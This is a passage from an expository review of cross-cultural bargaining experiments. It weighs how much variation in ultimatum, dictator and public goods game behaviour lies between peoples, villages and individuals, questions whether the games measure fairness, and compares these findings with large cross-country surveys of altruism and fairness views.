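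The theory would then predict that offers differ between villages of the same people if some villages trade more than others. The Tsimane do not fit this prediction, because their offers varied from village to village but not with distance from the market town.

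## Do neighbouring villages differ as much as different peoples?

Tsimane offers varied from village to village, and distance to market did not explain why. If average offers are 28 per cent in one village and 51 per cent in another village of the same people, a researcher who visits only one will get the wrong figure for the whole people, and may mistake a difference between villages for a difference between cultures.

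Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, objected that studies of small-scale societies had mostly sampled one population in each society, which mixes cultural differences with differences in environment. Two villages of different peoples differ in language and custom, but usually also in size, wealth and how many relatives live nearby, and any of these might change how people share.

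### How much of the variation lies between groups

In the first round, a proposer's society accounted for 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and researchers can split it into a part between groups and a part within them.

Suppose four people in one society offer 20, 40, 40 and 60, and four in another offer 30, 50, 50 and 70. The societies average 40 and 50, and all eight people average 45. The variance around 45 is 225, and the variance around each society's own average is 200. The difference of 25 comes from the gap between the two averages, so 11 per cent of the variance (25/225) lies between the societies and 89 per cent within them.

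A share of about 12 per cent is therefore compatible with a gap of 10 points between averages, which is large in this field. But in the example, someone who knows each player's society will still typically be wrong by about 14 points, compared with 15 for someone who guesses 45 for everybody.

Some of the variance in bargaining behaviour lies between peoples, some between villages of the same people, and the rest between individuals in the same village. Researchers can estimate the variance between villages only if they visit several villages of each people.

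### Public goods in sixteen villages

Lamba and Mace ran their experiments with the Pahari Korwa of central India, a fairly isolated people who still depend on hunting and gathering. In 16 villages, 301 people played a public goods game with money, and 302 played a second game with salt. About 4 per cent of the variation in money contributions lay between villages, which Lamba and Mace considered roughly comparable to the 12 per cent between societies in the first round. They concluded that population and local environment drive the variation, and that culture need not play a part.

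The researchers who had run the two rounds replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2012). They point out that the first-round figure of 12 per cent is three times the Korwa figure of 4 per cent, and that the first-round figure comes from an ultimatum game while the Korwa figure comes from a public goods game. Among the Tsimane, who had played both games, 27 per cent of the variation in the public goods game lay between villages, compared with 13 per cent in the ultimatum game. If the same ratio held in India, the Korwa figure for an ultimatum game would be about 2 per cent, a sixth of the first-round figure.

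That last step is weak, because it applies a ratio from five villages in Bolivia to a different people. The Tsimane figure is also a problem for Henrich and colleagues, because differences between Tsimane villages accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in Tsimane ultimatum offers, about the same share as differences between societies accounted for in the first round.

Henrich and colleagues also deny that they had mostly sampled single communities. They write that 8 of 15 first-round sites included two or more communities, though their own table lists seven such sites and seven small-scale sites with only one. "Mostly" was therefore a slight exaggeration. In the second round, 11 of 16 sites (counting the Emory students as one) had more than one community, which let the team estimate all three levels. The table gives the percentage of the variance at each level. The last column is what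 remains after subtracting the other two.

| Measure | Between peoples or sites | Between communities at the same site | Between individuals in the same community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator offers | 10.5 | 4.5 | 85.0 |
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5 | 3.0 | 73.5 |
| Offers in the third-party punishment game | 10.0 | 4.3 | 85.7 |
| Minimum acceptable offer | 29.5 | 1.8 | 68.7 |
| Lowest offer that onlookers left unfined | 37.9 | 2.8 | 59.3 |

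On these figures, peoples differ from one another far more than their villages do, especially in which offers they refuse. This is the best evidence against Lamba and Mace's comparison, but it probably overstates how much peoples differ. Most sites had their own researcher, so any quirks in how that researcher ran the sessions count as differences between sites, while villages at the same site shared a researcher. The estimate for communities is also imprecise, because the 11 sites with more than one community had only 29 between them, and none had more than four.

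Henrich and colleagues are also sceptical of the characteristics Lamba and Mace found important. Age and the number of guests a person invited to a festival predicted contributions of money, while the number of adult sisters and village size predicted cooperation over salt. Henrich and colleagues ask why sisters should matter for salt and not for money. Lamba and Mace tested dozens of variables, and of 40 variables with no real effect, about two would look significant by chance.

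Village size is the exception. Korwa in larger villages cooperated less over salt, and Henrich and colleagues accept that this pattern is real. They expect cooperation to fall as communities grow, and they see their theory of markets and norms as explaining how some societies avoided this decline.

### The ultimatum game in 21 villages

Henrich and colleagues had objected that a public goods game cannot be compared with an ultimatum game. In *The evolution of fairness*, Lamba and Mace (2013) report results from an ultimatum game they ran in 21 Pahari Korwa villages. Each of the 340 players took part once, as proposer or responder, and did not know their partner. According to an article by Nicholas Hune-Brown, quoted in The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014), the sum to be divided was 100 rupees, about two days' pay in the region, and responders in every village took the money.

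Lamba and Mace define fairness norms as "culturally transmitted equilibria", in which people's expectations match and nobody gains by departing from the norm. If all Korwa shared such a norm, proposers in different villages should offer similar amounts, and their offers should correspond to what responders demand. The Korwa did not behave this way. Lamba and Mace conclude that ideas of a fair division can vary within a language group, and that people's local environments may be central in shaping them.

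The near absence of refusals is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem, because a responder who accepts any offer may still believe that one division is right, as most of the villagers interviewed on Yasawa did.

Chance could also explain some of the differences in offers between villages. With 340 players in 21 villages, each village had about eight proposers. If individual offers varied as much as they did in the second round, with a standard deviation of 16 points, each village's average would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Even if all 21 villages had the same norm, chance would typically put about 20 points between the highest average and the lowest. Multilevel models, which estimate the variance at each level together, can separate chance from real differences, but eight offers are too few to learn much about any single village.

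### Nine Tsimane villages

Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture sometimes matters*, had larger samples in each village and also asked the players what they expected. Their main experiment was a dictator game in nine Tsimane villages within a few hours' travel of the same market town. In each village, 20 to 25 dividers split 20 bolivianos, most of a day's wage, with an anonymous neighbour. Recipients guessed the most common offer in their village and earned 5 bolivianos if they were right. The researchers also asked people what amount it would be *ruijsis* ("appropriate") to give, because the Tsimane language has no word for "fair". The table gives the averages, in per cent of the sum.

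| Village | What dividers gave | What recipients guessed | What recipients called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chacal | 51 | 38 | 63 |
| La Cruz | 50 | 32 | 33 |
| Cedral | 47 | 38 | 46 |
| San Miguel | 43 | 32 | 32 |
| Jamanchi | 39 | 27 | not asked |
| San Antonio | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| Campo Bello | 36 | 23 | 43 |
| Tacuaral | 35 | 23 | 21 |
| Jerusalem | 28 | 33 | 32 |

The averages in these nine Tsimane villages span 23 points, compared with 21 for the fifteen populations in the second round, which ranged from Siberia to Fiji. Part of the Tsimane spread is chance, which alone would typically produce a gap of about 11 points between the highest and lowest of nine villages this size. But 14 of the 36 pairs of villages differed significantly, when about two would if the villages were all the same.

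The village a person lived in explained 10 per cent of the variation in giving. The differences between villages remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, schooling, knowledge of Spanish, crop sales, visits to town and how urgently people needed the money. They also tested whether features of the villages could explain these differences. Population made no difference. People in villages that dealt often with loggers gave about 7 points less, but no such feature predicted giving nearly as well as the village itself.

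People knew something about how their own village behaved. In six villages, their guesses fitted the local pattern better than the pattern in most of the other villages. But in eight villages, dividers gave more than recipients had expected. In Chacal, recipients thought 63 per cent was the correct share and expected 38 per cent, while dividers gave 51 per cent.

These results suggest some kind of local norm. Gurven and colleagues tested whether villages differ because their people hold different ideas of what is fair. If so, the effect of village should disappear once each player's own idea of fairness is taken into account, but it remained just as strong. The researchers therefore suspect that the differences reflect passing "moods" in small groups, which a quarrel, a football match or a drinking party can shift, rather than stable rules. The Tsimane have no rules for sharing meat, often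 turn their backs on others while eating, and seldom punish stinginess, so there is little to hold a village to one standard.

In a second version of the game, the experimenters told players that they would announce everyone's name and gift at the end. Average giving rose from 41 to 45 per cent, and differences between villages fell to about 5 per cent of the variation. The spread of gifts within each village stayed about the same, although a strong rule about giving should have narrowed it once players knew their neighbours would hear what they gave.

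### Neighbourhoods and resettled villages

Henrich and colleagues had already noticed that villages differ most from one another in the smallest-scale societies. They report much less variation between communities in large societies, at least in the ultimatum game, but suggest that studies of university students may understate it.

Giving in the dictator game can differ widely within an industrialised country. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran the game with randomly chosen residents of two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne, in England, one affluent and one deprived but otherwise similar in most ways. On average, people gave close to half the sum in the affluent neighbourhood and close to a tenth in the deprived one. That gap is nearly twice the gap between the most and least generous populations of the second round.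 Few would say that the two neighbourhoods belong to different cultures in the sense that the Hadza and the Gusii do. However, they were chosen to be far apart in wealth, so the gap does not show how much English neighbourhoods usually differ.

In Zimbabwe, a land reform in the 1980s moved some Shona families into new villages, where fewer of their neighbours were relatives. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* re-examines ultimatum games played by 234 resettled and traditional villagers, the same number as in the 117 Shona pairs of the first round. The analysis assumes that players are less satisfied when a division is unfair, and that they make mistakes more often when the mistakes make little difference to them. It estimates how strongly each community cares about fairness, and finds fairer play after resettlement. These villagers share a language and a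 history, so a change of neighbours may have been enough to alter how they bargain. But the families who moved may already have differed from those who stayed.

### Different peoples in the same place

*The Ultimatum Game in Southwestern Tanzania* (Paciotti and Hadley, 2003) compares two peoples of the same region, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe. They played very differently, and each people's institutions, meaning its customs and organisations for working together, predicted how its members behaved. Henrich and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that differences between peoples can be sharp even among neighbours.

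The team's own comparisons had mixed results. The Achuar and Quichua who lived in one Ecuadorian village made very different offers, while the Au and Gnau villages in Papua New Guinea, which are only 1.5 kilometres apart but have different languages, did not differ significantly. In Mongolia, Francisco Gil-White found both similarities and differences between Torguud and Kazakh herders, and suggested that local norms had adapted to ecological pressures.

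If the environment alone determined how people play, the Achuar and the Quichua should have made similar offers. But each of these studies compares only one or two communities of each people, so the Sukuma and Pimbwe could differ for whatever reason Chacal and Jerusalem do. Lamba and Mace's objection applies to these studies as much as to the larger projects.

### Norms that belong to villages

People who speak the same language can have different norms. Henrich and colleagues reply that people learn what to expect in particular situations from those around them, and that norms can change with local conditions. On this view, a village that has adapted its norm to scarce game or nearby loggers still has a norm, so a link between behaviour and environment does not show that culture is unimportant.

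*A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition, not by social policing* (2025) reports that households who farm land together usually split the harvest equally, even when one has supplied more workers. In an ultimatum game where the proposer's household had contributed twice as many labourers as the responder's, 13 of 21 proposers offered the equal household split or more, but only 4 of those 13 thought it the best rule. Most of the 21 preferred a division in proportion to labour. People can therefore follow a village custom that they would not choose, and asking them what is fair may not reveal the custom.

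Henrich and colleagues add that a game may not remind people of any norm, in which case self-interest, kinship and other influences should matter more, and villages should differ wherever those influences do. They suggest this for the Korwa. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because researchers can explain similar behaviour by a shared norm and different behaviour by the game's failure to bring one to mind. They can test the theory only if they first establish, from interviews or from how people divide things in daily life, which norm a game should bring to mind and in which villages.

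If a village has a norm, its average should stay much the same over a few years, even after some residents leave, and newcomers should come to behave like their neighbours. If local circumstances matter most, averages should move when harvests fail or loggers arrive. The Tsimane evidence is thin on both points. Length of residence did not significantly predict giving, but only about 5 per cent of the players had arrived recently. In one other village that played the dictator game twice, two years apart, the average fell by 6 points.

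To separate differences between villages from differences between peoples, the same researchers need to visit many villages of each people. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* comes closer to this than most studies, with 720 people in 36 villages playing a dictator game and two games about shared resources. The researchers classified the villages by how many women leave their home community, so they could compare villages on this as well as on language. With 20 players in each village, a village's average would still have a margin of error of about 7 points if people varied as much as they did in the second round. A similar study of the ultimatum game would need to ask every responder whether they would refuse each possible offer, because the largest differences between peoples in the second round were in what they would refuse.

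## Do the games measure fairness at all?

Visiting more villages would not settle much if people in different villages were in effect playing different games. Critics have argued that the researchers ran the game differently from place to place, that some players misunderstood it, and that players did not see it as a question of fair division. Others doubt that the game has much to do with how people share in daily life. Many of these criticisms appeared in commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed with the 2005 paper on the first fifteen societies.

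### Eight differences in procedure

Henrich and colleagues list eight ways in which the procedure varied in the first round. In Lamalera, Michael Alvard used cigarettes instead of cash. Researchers showed responders invented offers there, in Mongolia and, in a few cases, among the Aché. Kim Hill compared the game to sharing meat, and John Patton invited the Achuar and the Quichua to a *minga*, a gathering for cooperative work such as clearing a field. Some researchers said that the money was for the pair, and others that it was for the proposer. They also differed in whether they explained the game to a group first, gathered the players in one place, or paid people for turning up. The eighth difference, whether they interviewed players afterwards, could hardly have affected the offers.

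Henrich and colleagues reply that these differences do not match the pattern of results. The table can be used to check this for four of the differences. Its averages are calculated from the figures in their paper, with each society counted once, and leave out sites that mixed the two procedures.

| Procedure | Societies | Average offer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Money was for the pair | 9 | 38 |
| Money was for the proposer | 5 | 40 |
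| Researcher explained the game to a group first | 6 | 42 |
| Researcher explained it only to individuals | 8 | 38 |
| Payment for turning up | 7 | 40 |
| No payment for turning up | 8 | 38 |
| Players gathered in one place | 9 | 42 |
| Researcher saw players one at a time | 4 | 35 |

Three of the four differences in procedure have little effect, but gathering the players may matter. The Hadza, the Mapuche, the Torguuds and the Kazakhs, who played one at a time, all offered between 33 and 36 per cent. Eight of the nine societies that gathered their players offered more. Chance alone would produce a split this clear about 3 times in 100, and more often across four comparisons. Scattered living could also explain the split, because researchers saw people one at a time where it was hard to bring everyone together, and people who live scattered may share less with non-relatives anyway. Henrich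 tried both methods with the Machiguenga and found no difference, but with 21 proposers in total he could have detected only a gap of well over 10 percentage points.

The cigarettes and the comparison with meat are harder to dismiss. The two highest averages in the first round, 57 per cent in Lamalera and 48 per cent among the Aché, come from the two sites where the procedure was most obviously not neutral. Without them the range would run from 25 to 44 per cent. The low end does not have this problem, because the Quichua offered 25 per cent even though Patton had invited them to a cooperative work party, which should have encouraged sharing if it had any effect.

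Henrich and colleagues also point out that changes in procedure usually have small effects on students. Describing the game as a seller naming a price, for example, shifts the average by about 10 per cent of the sum, whereas the gap between the Machiguenga and the Los Angeles students was 22 points. But they accept that some variations in method might matter a lot in some places and not in others, and they cite a study in which framing strongly influenced how much Japanese students cooperated but had no such effect on Americans.

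### The same experimenter in different places

The best reply to the objection about procedure comes from researchers who used one protocol with several peoples. Henrich found average offers of 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, 48 per cent among the Los Angeles students and 34 per cent among the Mapuche. Patton found 25 per cent among the Quichua and 43 per cent among the Achuar. Because he paired the two peoples at random, proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The 18-point gap is about three times what chance would typically produce, if individual offers varied as much as they did in the second round.

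The public goods game gave similar results. With the same protocol and experimenters, the Machiguenga contributed 22 per cent of their money and students at the University of Michigan 43 per cent. The Mapuche contributed about 34 per cent and their non-Mapuche neighbours, whom they call Huinca, 58 per cent. The second comparison is weaker, because only twelve people from each group played and chance alone could produce a difference at least that large about 9 times in 100.

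Experimenters who ran the games in more than one society did not always find a difference between those societies, as with the Au and the Gnau. If the procedure were creating differences by accident, it would probably have created some in these cases too.

None of this identifies the cause of the differences. Researchers cannot assign people to cultures at random, so Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban, in one of the printed commentaries, call such studies quasi-experiments. The Achuar and the Quichua differ in more than their norms about sharing. Douglas Kenrick and Jill Sundie suggest, for example, that the Quichua may have offered little because they thought they were playing against another people. They acknowledge that this would not explain why the Achuar, who faced the same pairings, were generous.

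Using one protocol everywhere also doesn't remove the experimenter's influence. Gerd Gigerenzer and Thalia Gigerenzer argue that the ultimatum game has a third player, the researcher, who provides the money and takes it back after a refusal. The proposer and responder don't know who the other is, but the researcher knows what both did. A proposer may therefore want to look generous to the researcher. A responder may want to look tough, or may accept a poor offer to avoid showing anger. Some responders may see accepting as taking money from a visitor and refusing as giving it back.

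Henrich and colleagues considered this kind of bias. Most of the Los Angeles students knew Henrich, as the Machiguenga did, and still played much as other Americans do. Across the sites, the time a researcher had spent in the field did not predict the average offer. Henrich and colleagues also argue that a close relationship with the researcher should make people more generous, but people in most of the societies offered less than students did. This argument holds for offers but not for refusals. If politeness towards a guest leads people to accept any offer, it could help explain why responders in several South American societies refused so few, and the researchers' evidence does not rule this out.

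*Economic models are not evolutionary models* (2005), another of the commentaries, questions whether players in small, close-knit groups can be anonymous. A villager might guess who the partner was, or expect the players' identities to come out later. If fear of discovery had driven the offers, people in the smallest communities should have offered the most, but in the second round they were among the least generous.

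### Did the players understand the game?

A player can pass a test of the rules and still understand little. Henrich therefore ranked the Mapuche players by how well they grasped the game's strategy and how well they could do the sums. Neither ranking predicted their choices. Frank Marlowe measured understanding among the Hadza by counting how many practice examples each person needed. The count was unrelated to how men played, but women who understood the game better made larger offers. Women in larger camps also offered more, so the researchers could not tell whether understanding or camp size explained the larger offers.

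Refusing hyper-fair offers is the behaviour that looks most like a mistake, but it is not confined to Melanesia. *Confusion or fairness in the field?*, by Bahry and Wilson, reports on games played with the strategy method in two multi-ethnic republics of Russia. Many responders refused low offers and accepted high ones, as students usually do, but almost as many refused both offers that were too low and offers that were too high. An unusually large proportion of proposers offered exactly half, which suggests that they expected such refusals.

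Random answers would rarely look like this. If a responder tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each of the eleven offers from 0 to 100, the accepted offers would form a single unbroken range only about 3 per cent of the time (66 of 2,048 possible sets of answers). A proposer facing responders who answered this way would also gain nothing by offering half, because a larger offer would be no more likely to be accepted than a small one.

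A consistent misunderstanding could still produce the pattern. A responder might think the experimenter was asking which divisions are right, rather than which ones they would accept, and so approve of half and reject both 10 and 90. These answers would be a poor plan for earning money. They would be good evidence of what the responder thought was fair, but poor evidence of what the responder would do if actually offered 90.

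Daniel Hruschka's work in rural Bangladesh shows how a standard method can fail without anyone noticing. Hruschka, Munira and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from failures of protocol in cross-cultural research*, point out that researchers have developed most of their tools with highly educated people who have unusual experiences and expectations. Hruschka's team was studying social discounting, the tendency to give up more for people one is close to. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* attributes the failure of the standard protocol to the different frameworks the Bangladeshi participants brought to the task. In an interview for ASU News' *Social scientists’ methods don’t always translate well between cultures* (2018), Hruschka compared the problem to dipping a kitchen thermometer into lava. A thermometer that explodes has plainly failed, he said, but failures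 in his field are seldom so obvious. His team spent four field seasons developing new tools.

Differences between populations persisted when researchers used better tools. *Generalizability is not optional* (Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) adapted the protocol for people in Bangladesh and Indonesia who had little schooling and little money. Americans gave more to people they were close to, but in Bangladesh and Indonesia closeness had no independent effect on generosity. The study's checks suggested that problems of method alone could not explain this difference. In the ultimatum game, too, the stricter procedure of the second round hardly narrowed the range of offers.

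### What do players think the game is about?

Someone who can work out the payoffs may still see the game as a gift, a sale, a debt or a test of character, and even the game's name can affect how people play. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. Todd Davies cites an experiment in which the payoffs stayed the same, but about a third of players cooperated when the experimenter called it the "Wall Street Game" and about two thirds when it was the "Community Game".

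Henrich and colleagues consider two ways daily life could shape play. People might acquire a general disposition, such as treating others equally, and apply it everywhere. Or they might liken the game to a familiar situation and follow the rule for that situation. The Orma fit the second description, because they applied the rule of the harambee to the public goods game but not to the ultimatum game. The researchers think both processes probably occur, to different degrees in different societies.

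Christophe Heintz thinks researchers who run these games underestimate how much offers depend on the way players interpret the game. He argues that players always have to interpret what the experimenter says, not only in the few cases where they mention that the game resembles something in their own lives. Few everyday dealings are anonymous or happen only once, so a good reputation is useful. People learn rules of thumb for building one, suited to the kinds of sharing and exchange around them, and they keep using those rules in a game where reputation can't matter. On this view, someone who offers 40 per cent may have no taste for fairness. Heintz thinks offers differ between societies because the rules of thumb differ, so researchers need to study how people bargain and share before they can interpret an offer.

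The economist Ken Binmore also thinks that players begin with whatever social norm the game brings to mind, but he expects them to change with experience. In public goods games that people play repeatedly with new partners, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing. The ultimatum game is different because any division can be a Nash equilibrium, so players who start near one division may stay there for a long time. He therefore thinks the results support game theorists' account of norms, and objects that Henrich and colleagues present them as a defeat for "economic man". If he is right, offers in a single game show which norm people started with, and differences between groups could persist even among experienced players.

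The good that players divide may also suggest a rule for sharing it. Gigerenzer and Gigerenzer point out that the Aché share meat and honey carefully but do not share bought goods in the same way. They also suggest that people tend to share cigarettes, so playing with cigarettes instead of money could have made the people of Lamalera seem more generous. An average offer may therefore describe only how a people treats one kind of property.

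Refusals can also be interpreted in more than one way. Simon Gächter, Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni ran a public goods game with students in four cities, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In one version, players could also fine other members of their group, paying one unit for every three the other person lost. The table gives average contributions and fines in game units. Here a free rider is someone who contributed less than the person imposing the fine, and a cooperator is someone who contributed at least as much.

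| City | Contribution without fines | Contribution with fines | Fine on free riders | Fine on cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 8.5 | 16.2 | 1.22 | 0.15 |
| Strasbourg | 8.0 | 11.3 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| Samara, Russia | 10.4 | 11.5 | 1.15 | 0.64 |

Without fines, contributions did not differ significantly among the four groups. With fines, they nearly doubled in Zurich but hardly rose in Samara, where players fined cooperators about four times as heavily as in Zurich. Gächter and colleagues think much of this was revenge by free riders who expected cooperators to fine them. Players who pay to hurt others are therefore not always enforcing fairness. Someone who refuses an offer of 20 per cent in the ultimatum game could likewise be expressing a norm or resentment of a player in a stronger position, and the recorded result would be the same.

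To test whether players are responding to the situation, Edmund Fantino, Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino and Arthur Kennelly propose having people who have moved from a village to a city play in both places. If the same person offers 25 per cent in the village and 45 per cent in the city, the offer depends on what that person expects of the people there, and a single figure for the person's sense of fairness would be misleading.

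### One sense of fairness and different claims to the money

If people interpret the game differently, they might play differently while agreeing about what is fair. Kenrick and Sundie suppose that people everywhere have similar psychological mechanisms for fairness and sharing, and that these adjust to local conditions. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber go further, holding that everyone has the same sense of fairness but reaches different judgments when they see different claims to the money.

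A made-up rule shows how this could work. Suppose everyone agrees that the proposer should first keep whatever part of the sum is already rightfully his or hers, and that the two players should then split the rest equally. If the proposer's part is a fraction c of the sum, the fair offer is

(1 − c)/2

Proposers may keep whatever they think is already theirs and split the rest equally. They would then offer 50 per cent if they thought none of the money was already theirs, and 40 per cent if they thought a fifth was. The Machiguenga average of 26 per cent would follow if proposers thought about 48 per cent was already theirs, perhaps because chance had given them the better role. The Machiguenga could then be following the same rule as the Los Angeles students, who offered 48 per cent.

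Experiments with students show that players' claims to the money affect their choices even within a single population. When players compete in a trivia contest for the role of proposer, the winners offer less and responders accept lower offers. The interviews with the Mapuche and the Yasawans also suggest that people's ideas of fairness may vary less than their choices, which did not always follow those ideas.

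Other evidence fits the theory less well. In the first round, proposers who heard that the money was for them offered 40 per cent on average, and those who heard that it was for the pair offered 38. The theory predicts that the first group would offer less, although one phrase in the instructions may not change whose money people think it is. Tsimane villages also disagreed widely about the correct share to give, and neighbours seem unlikely to disagree so much about who owned the money. A rule like the one above cannot produce hyper-fair offers, which were common among the Au and the Gnau, unless players think that the responder has the larger claim.

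The theory's main weakness is that c can be chosen to fit any offer up to half. To test the theory, researchers would have to ask players whose money it is before they decide, and check whether the answers predict the offers. They could also make the claims explicit, for example by having both players earn known parts of the sum. If offers then became similar across societies, that would support the universal theory, but if large differences remained, learned fairness norms would be the better explanation.

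The answer affects whether people could agree on a rule of division. If they disagree only about who has a claim to what, they might accept a common rule once the claims are clear, but clarifying the claims would not be enough if they have learned different rules.

### Does play match how people share?

When Henrich and colleagues compared offers with local customs in the 2005 paper, they said they had the modest aim of exploring whether the two might be connected.

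Groups that offer more in the ultimatum game also seem to contribute more in the public goods game. Across six groups that played both, average offers and average contributions had a correlation of 0.79. With only six cases, chance would produce a correlation that strong about 6 times in 100. Even if the correlation is real, it might reflect how people deal with visiting researchers and their money rather than how they share with neighbours.

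The first-round results for the Hadza suggest that offers depend partly on where people are living at the time. The 26 proposers in the largest camp, which was three times the size of the next, offered 40 per cent on average, while the 29 proposers in the four smaller camps offered 27 per cent. Hadza camps are temporary and people often move between them, so if offers reflected a fixed personal taste for fairness, they should not differ much from camp to camp. The evidence is limited because there was only one large camp.

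Daniel Krupp and colleagues say that the link between offers and market integration or cooperation at least partly answers the complaint that experimental games have little to do with life outside them. But market integration and cooperation describe how people make a living, not how much they give away. A society that depends on trade could have a high average offer even if its most generous players were stingy with their neighbours. Krupp and colleagues also ask researchers to use other methods to check whether the same experiment measures the same thing in each culture.

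Using averages that Oosterbeek and colleagues had collected, Randolph Grace and Simon Kemp found that responders refused more offers in countries that spent a larger share of national income on health and pensions, with a correlation of 0.51. Proposers there seemed to offer less, though that link was weaker. People used to good treatment may refuse bad offers, or people with a welfare system to fall back on might have less to lose by refusing. Grace and Kemp point out that they could have explained the opposite results just as easily. They conclude that researchers have not yet shown what behaviour outside the laboratory the game predicts.

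The game would still be useful even if offers differed from daily sharing, because anonymity removes many of the reasons people have to share. Hadza who share meat for fear of gossip have no such reason to share with an anonymous partner, so researchers should compare their low offers with what they do when nobody is watching.

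## What do larger studies of sharing across countries show?

In the second round of games in small-scale societies, most sites had only about 30 proposers. Surveys and online experiments now reach tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries, and some draw samples from whole populations instead of from students or villagers. But their questions have to be simpler, and few of these studies let anyone refuse an offer.

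### Giving and revenge in 76 countries

The largest of these samples is in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The polling company Gallup put the study's questions to 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012, usually about 1,000 in each. The samples are representative, and the countries hold about 90 per cent of the world's population.

Respondents answered survey questions instead of playing games. To measure altruism, interviewers asked them to imagine unexpectedly receiving 1,000 euros, or a comparable local sum, and to say how much they would donate. Respondents also rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how willing they were to give to good causes. To measure negative reciprocity, or readiness to retaliate, the survey asked them to rate how willing they were to take revenge for very unjust treatment, even if it left them worse off, and to punish someone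 who had been unfair to them or to a third person. The team had tested many questions in Germany and kept those that best predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

Only about 10 per cent of the variation in answers was between countries. For altruism the figure was 12.3 per cent, almost the same as the between-society share for ultimatum offers in the first round of games. If scores within each country follow a bell curve, two countries picked at random would typically differ by about 0.4 standard deviations in average altruism. A person from the more altruistic country would then outscore a person from the other about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if the countries were identical.

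These shares are too low if people answer carelessly or would answer differently on another day. Such noise adds to the variation between individuals but almost cancels out in an average of 1,000 people. If half of the variation in answers is noise, the true share of variation between countries is twice the measured one. Falk and colleagues report that when people answer a single question of this kind twice, their answers usually correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, which would mean that a little under half of the variation is noise. The table shows the measured shares for the four social measures and what they become under two assumptions about noise.

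| Measure | Between countries, as measured (%) | If half the variation is noise (%) | If two thirds is noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 12.3 | 25 | 37 |
| Positive reciprocity (returning favours) | 12.0 | 24 | 36 |
| Trust | 8.2 | 16 | 25 |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0 | 14 | 21 |

Even under the harsher assumption, most of the variation is between people in the same country. A single offer in a game is also a noisy measure, so the shares from the small-scale societies may be too low.

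The survey and the games gave different results on punishment. In the second round of games, peoples differed most in which offers they refused or fined, with about 30 to 38 per cent of the variation lying between peoples. In the survey, countries differed least in negative reciprocity. One possible reason is that people rate themselves against those around them. If a Gusii farmer and a Tsimane gardener each think they are about as vengeful as their neighbours, both might answer 5, even though the Gusii refuse low offers and the Tsimane accept them. Falk and colleagues compared respondents' ratings of their own maths skills only within countries, because people in different countries might interpret the question differently. People might also interpret the questions on negative reciprocity differently, and the survey measured it only by self-ratings. But the games may also exaggerate the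 differences, because different researchers ran them among most of the peoples.

The survey did not support the claim that populations that punish more are more altruistic. Across the 76 countries, the correlation between average altruism and average negative reciprocity was −0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero. Altruism was instead closely correlated with returning favours (0.71). Hofstede's individualism scores predicted altruism no better than they had predicted offers in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues.

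Nobody gave away real money, so the answers might reflect only what people like to say about themselves. Falk and colleagues found that, in almost every country, people who scored higher on the social measures were more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers. This supports the measures, though respondents reported those activities themselves.

### Disagreement about luck

Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden published *Fairness Across the World* in September 2026. In their study, more than 65,000 people in 60 countries decided, as third parties, whether to redistribute real money between two workers. According to AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *Luck or merit?*, these were real workers on an online labour platform, and the bonus could depend on their performance or on a lottery.

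Views of fairness varied significantly from country to country, and most of the disagreement was about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. People in Switzerland tended to accept inequality from work and were more open to correcting inequality from luck. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing money that others had gained by chance. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norway and China were at opposite ends of the range. *Attitudes to inequality* (2022), an earlier paper by the same four economists, concluded that fairness preferences differ within countries as well as between them, and that richer people are more inclined to reward merit.

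This disagreement matters for the ultimatum game because luck usually decides who becomes the proposer. Someone who thinks it is fair for lucky people to keep their winnings has less reason to resent a low offer. Several Machiguenga responders reasoned similarly, telling Henrich that they had been unlucky not to be the proposer. If this is right, responders in China and India should refuse low offers less often than responders in Norway. The meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues can't test this because it had no results from China or India. The Pahari Korwa of India did accept nearly every offer, but they are a small, isolated people who may have little in common with the average Indian respondent.

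### Which kind of unfairness do children refuse?

If people learn fairness norms from others, children in different societies should differ more in how they judge fairness as they get older. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States.

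Blake and colleagues seated pairs of children of similar age facing each other across an apparatus with two trays. An experimenter put treats on the trays, and one child, the actor, pulled a green handle to accept the division or a red one to reject it. Accepting tipped the treats out to both children, and rejecting dropped them into a bowl where neither could have them. Each actor made 16 decisions, half about equal divisions of one treat each and half about unequal ones. In the unequal divisions, some actors were always offered one treat while the other child was offered four, and for other actors these amounts were reversed. The researchers counted children as averse to inequity if they rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

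Children in all seven societies rejected splits that gave them less than their partner. They began doing so at 4 to 6 years old in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in Mexico. This tendency strengthened with age everywhere except Mexico. Only older children in the United States, Canada and Uganda rejected splits that gave them more than their partner.

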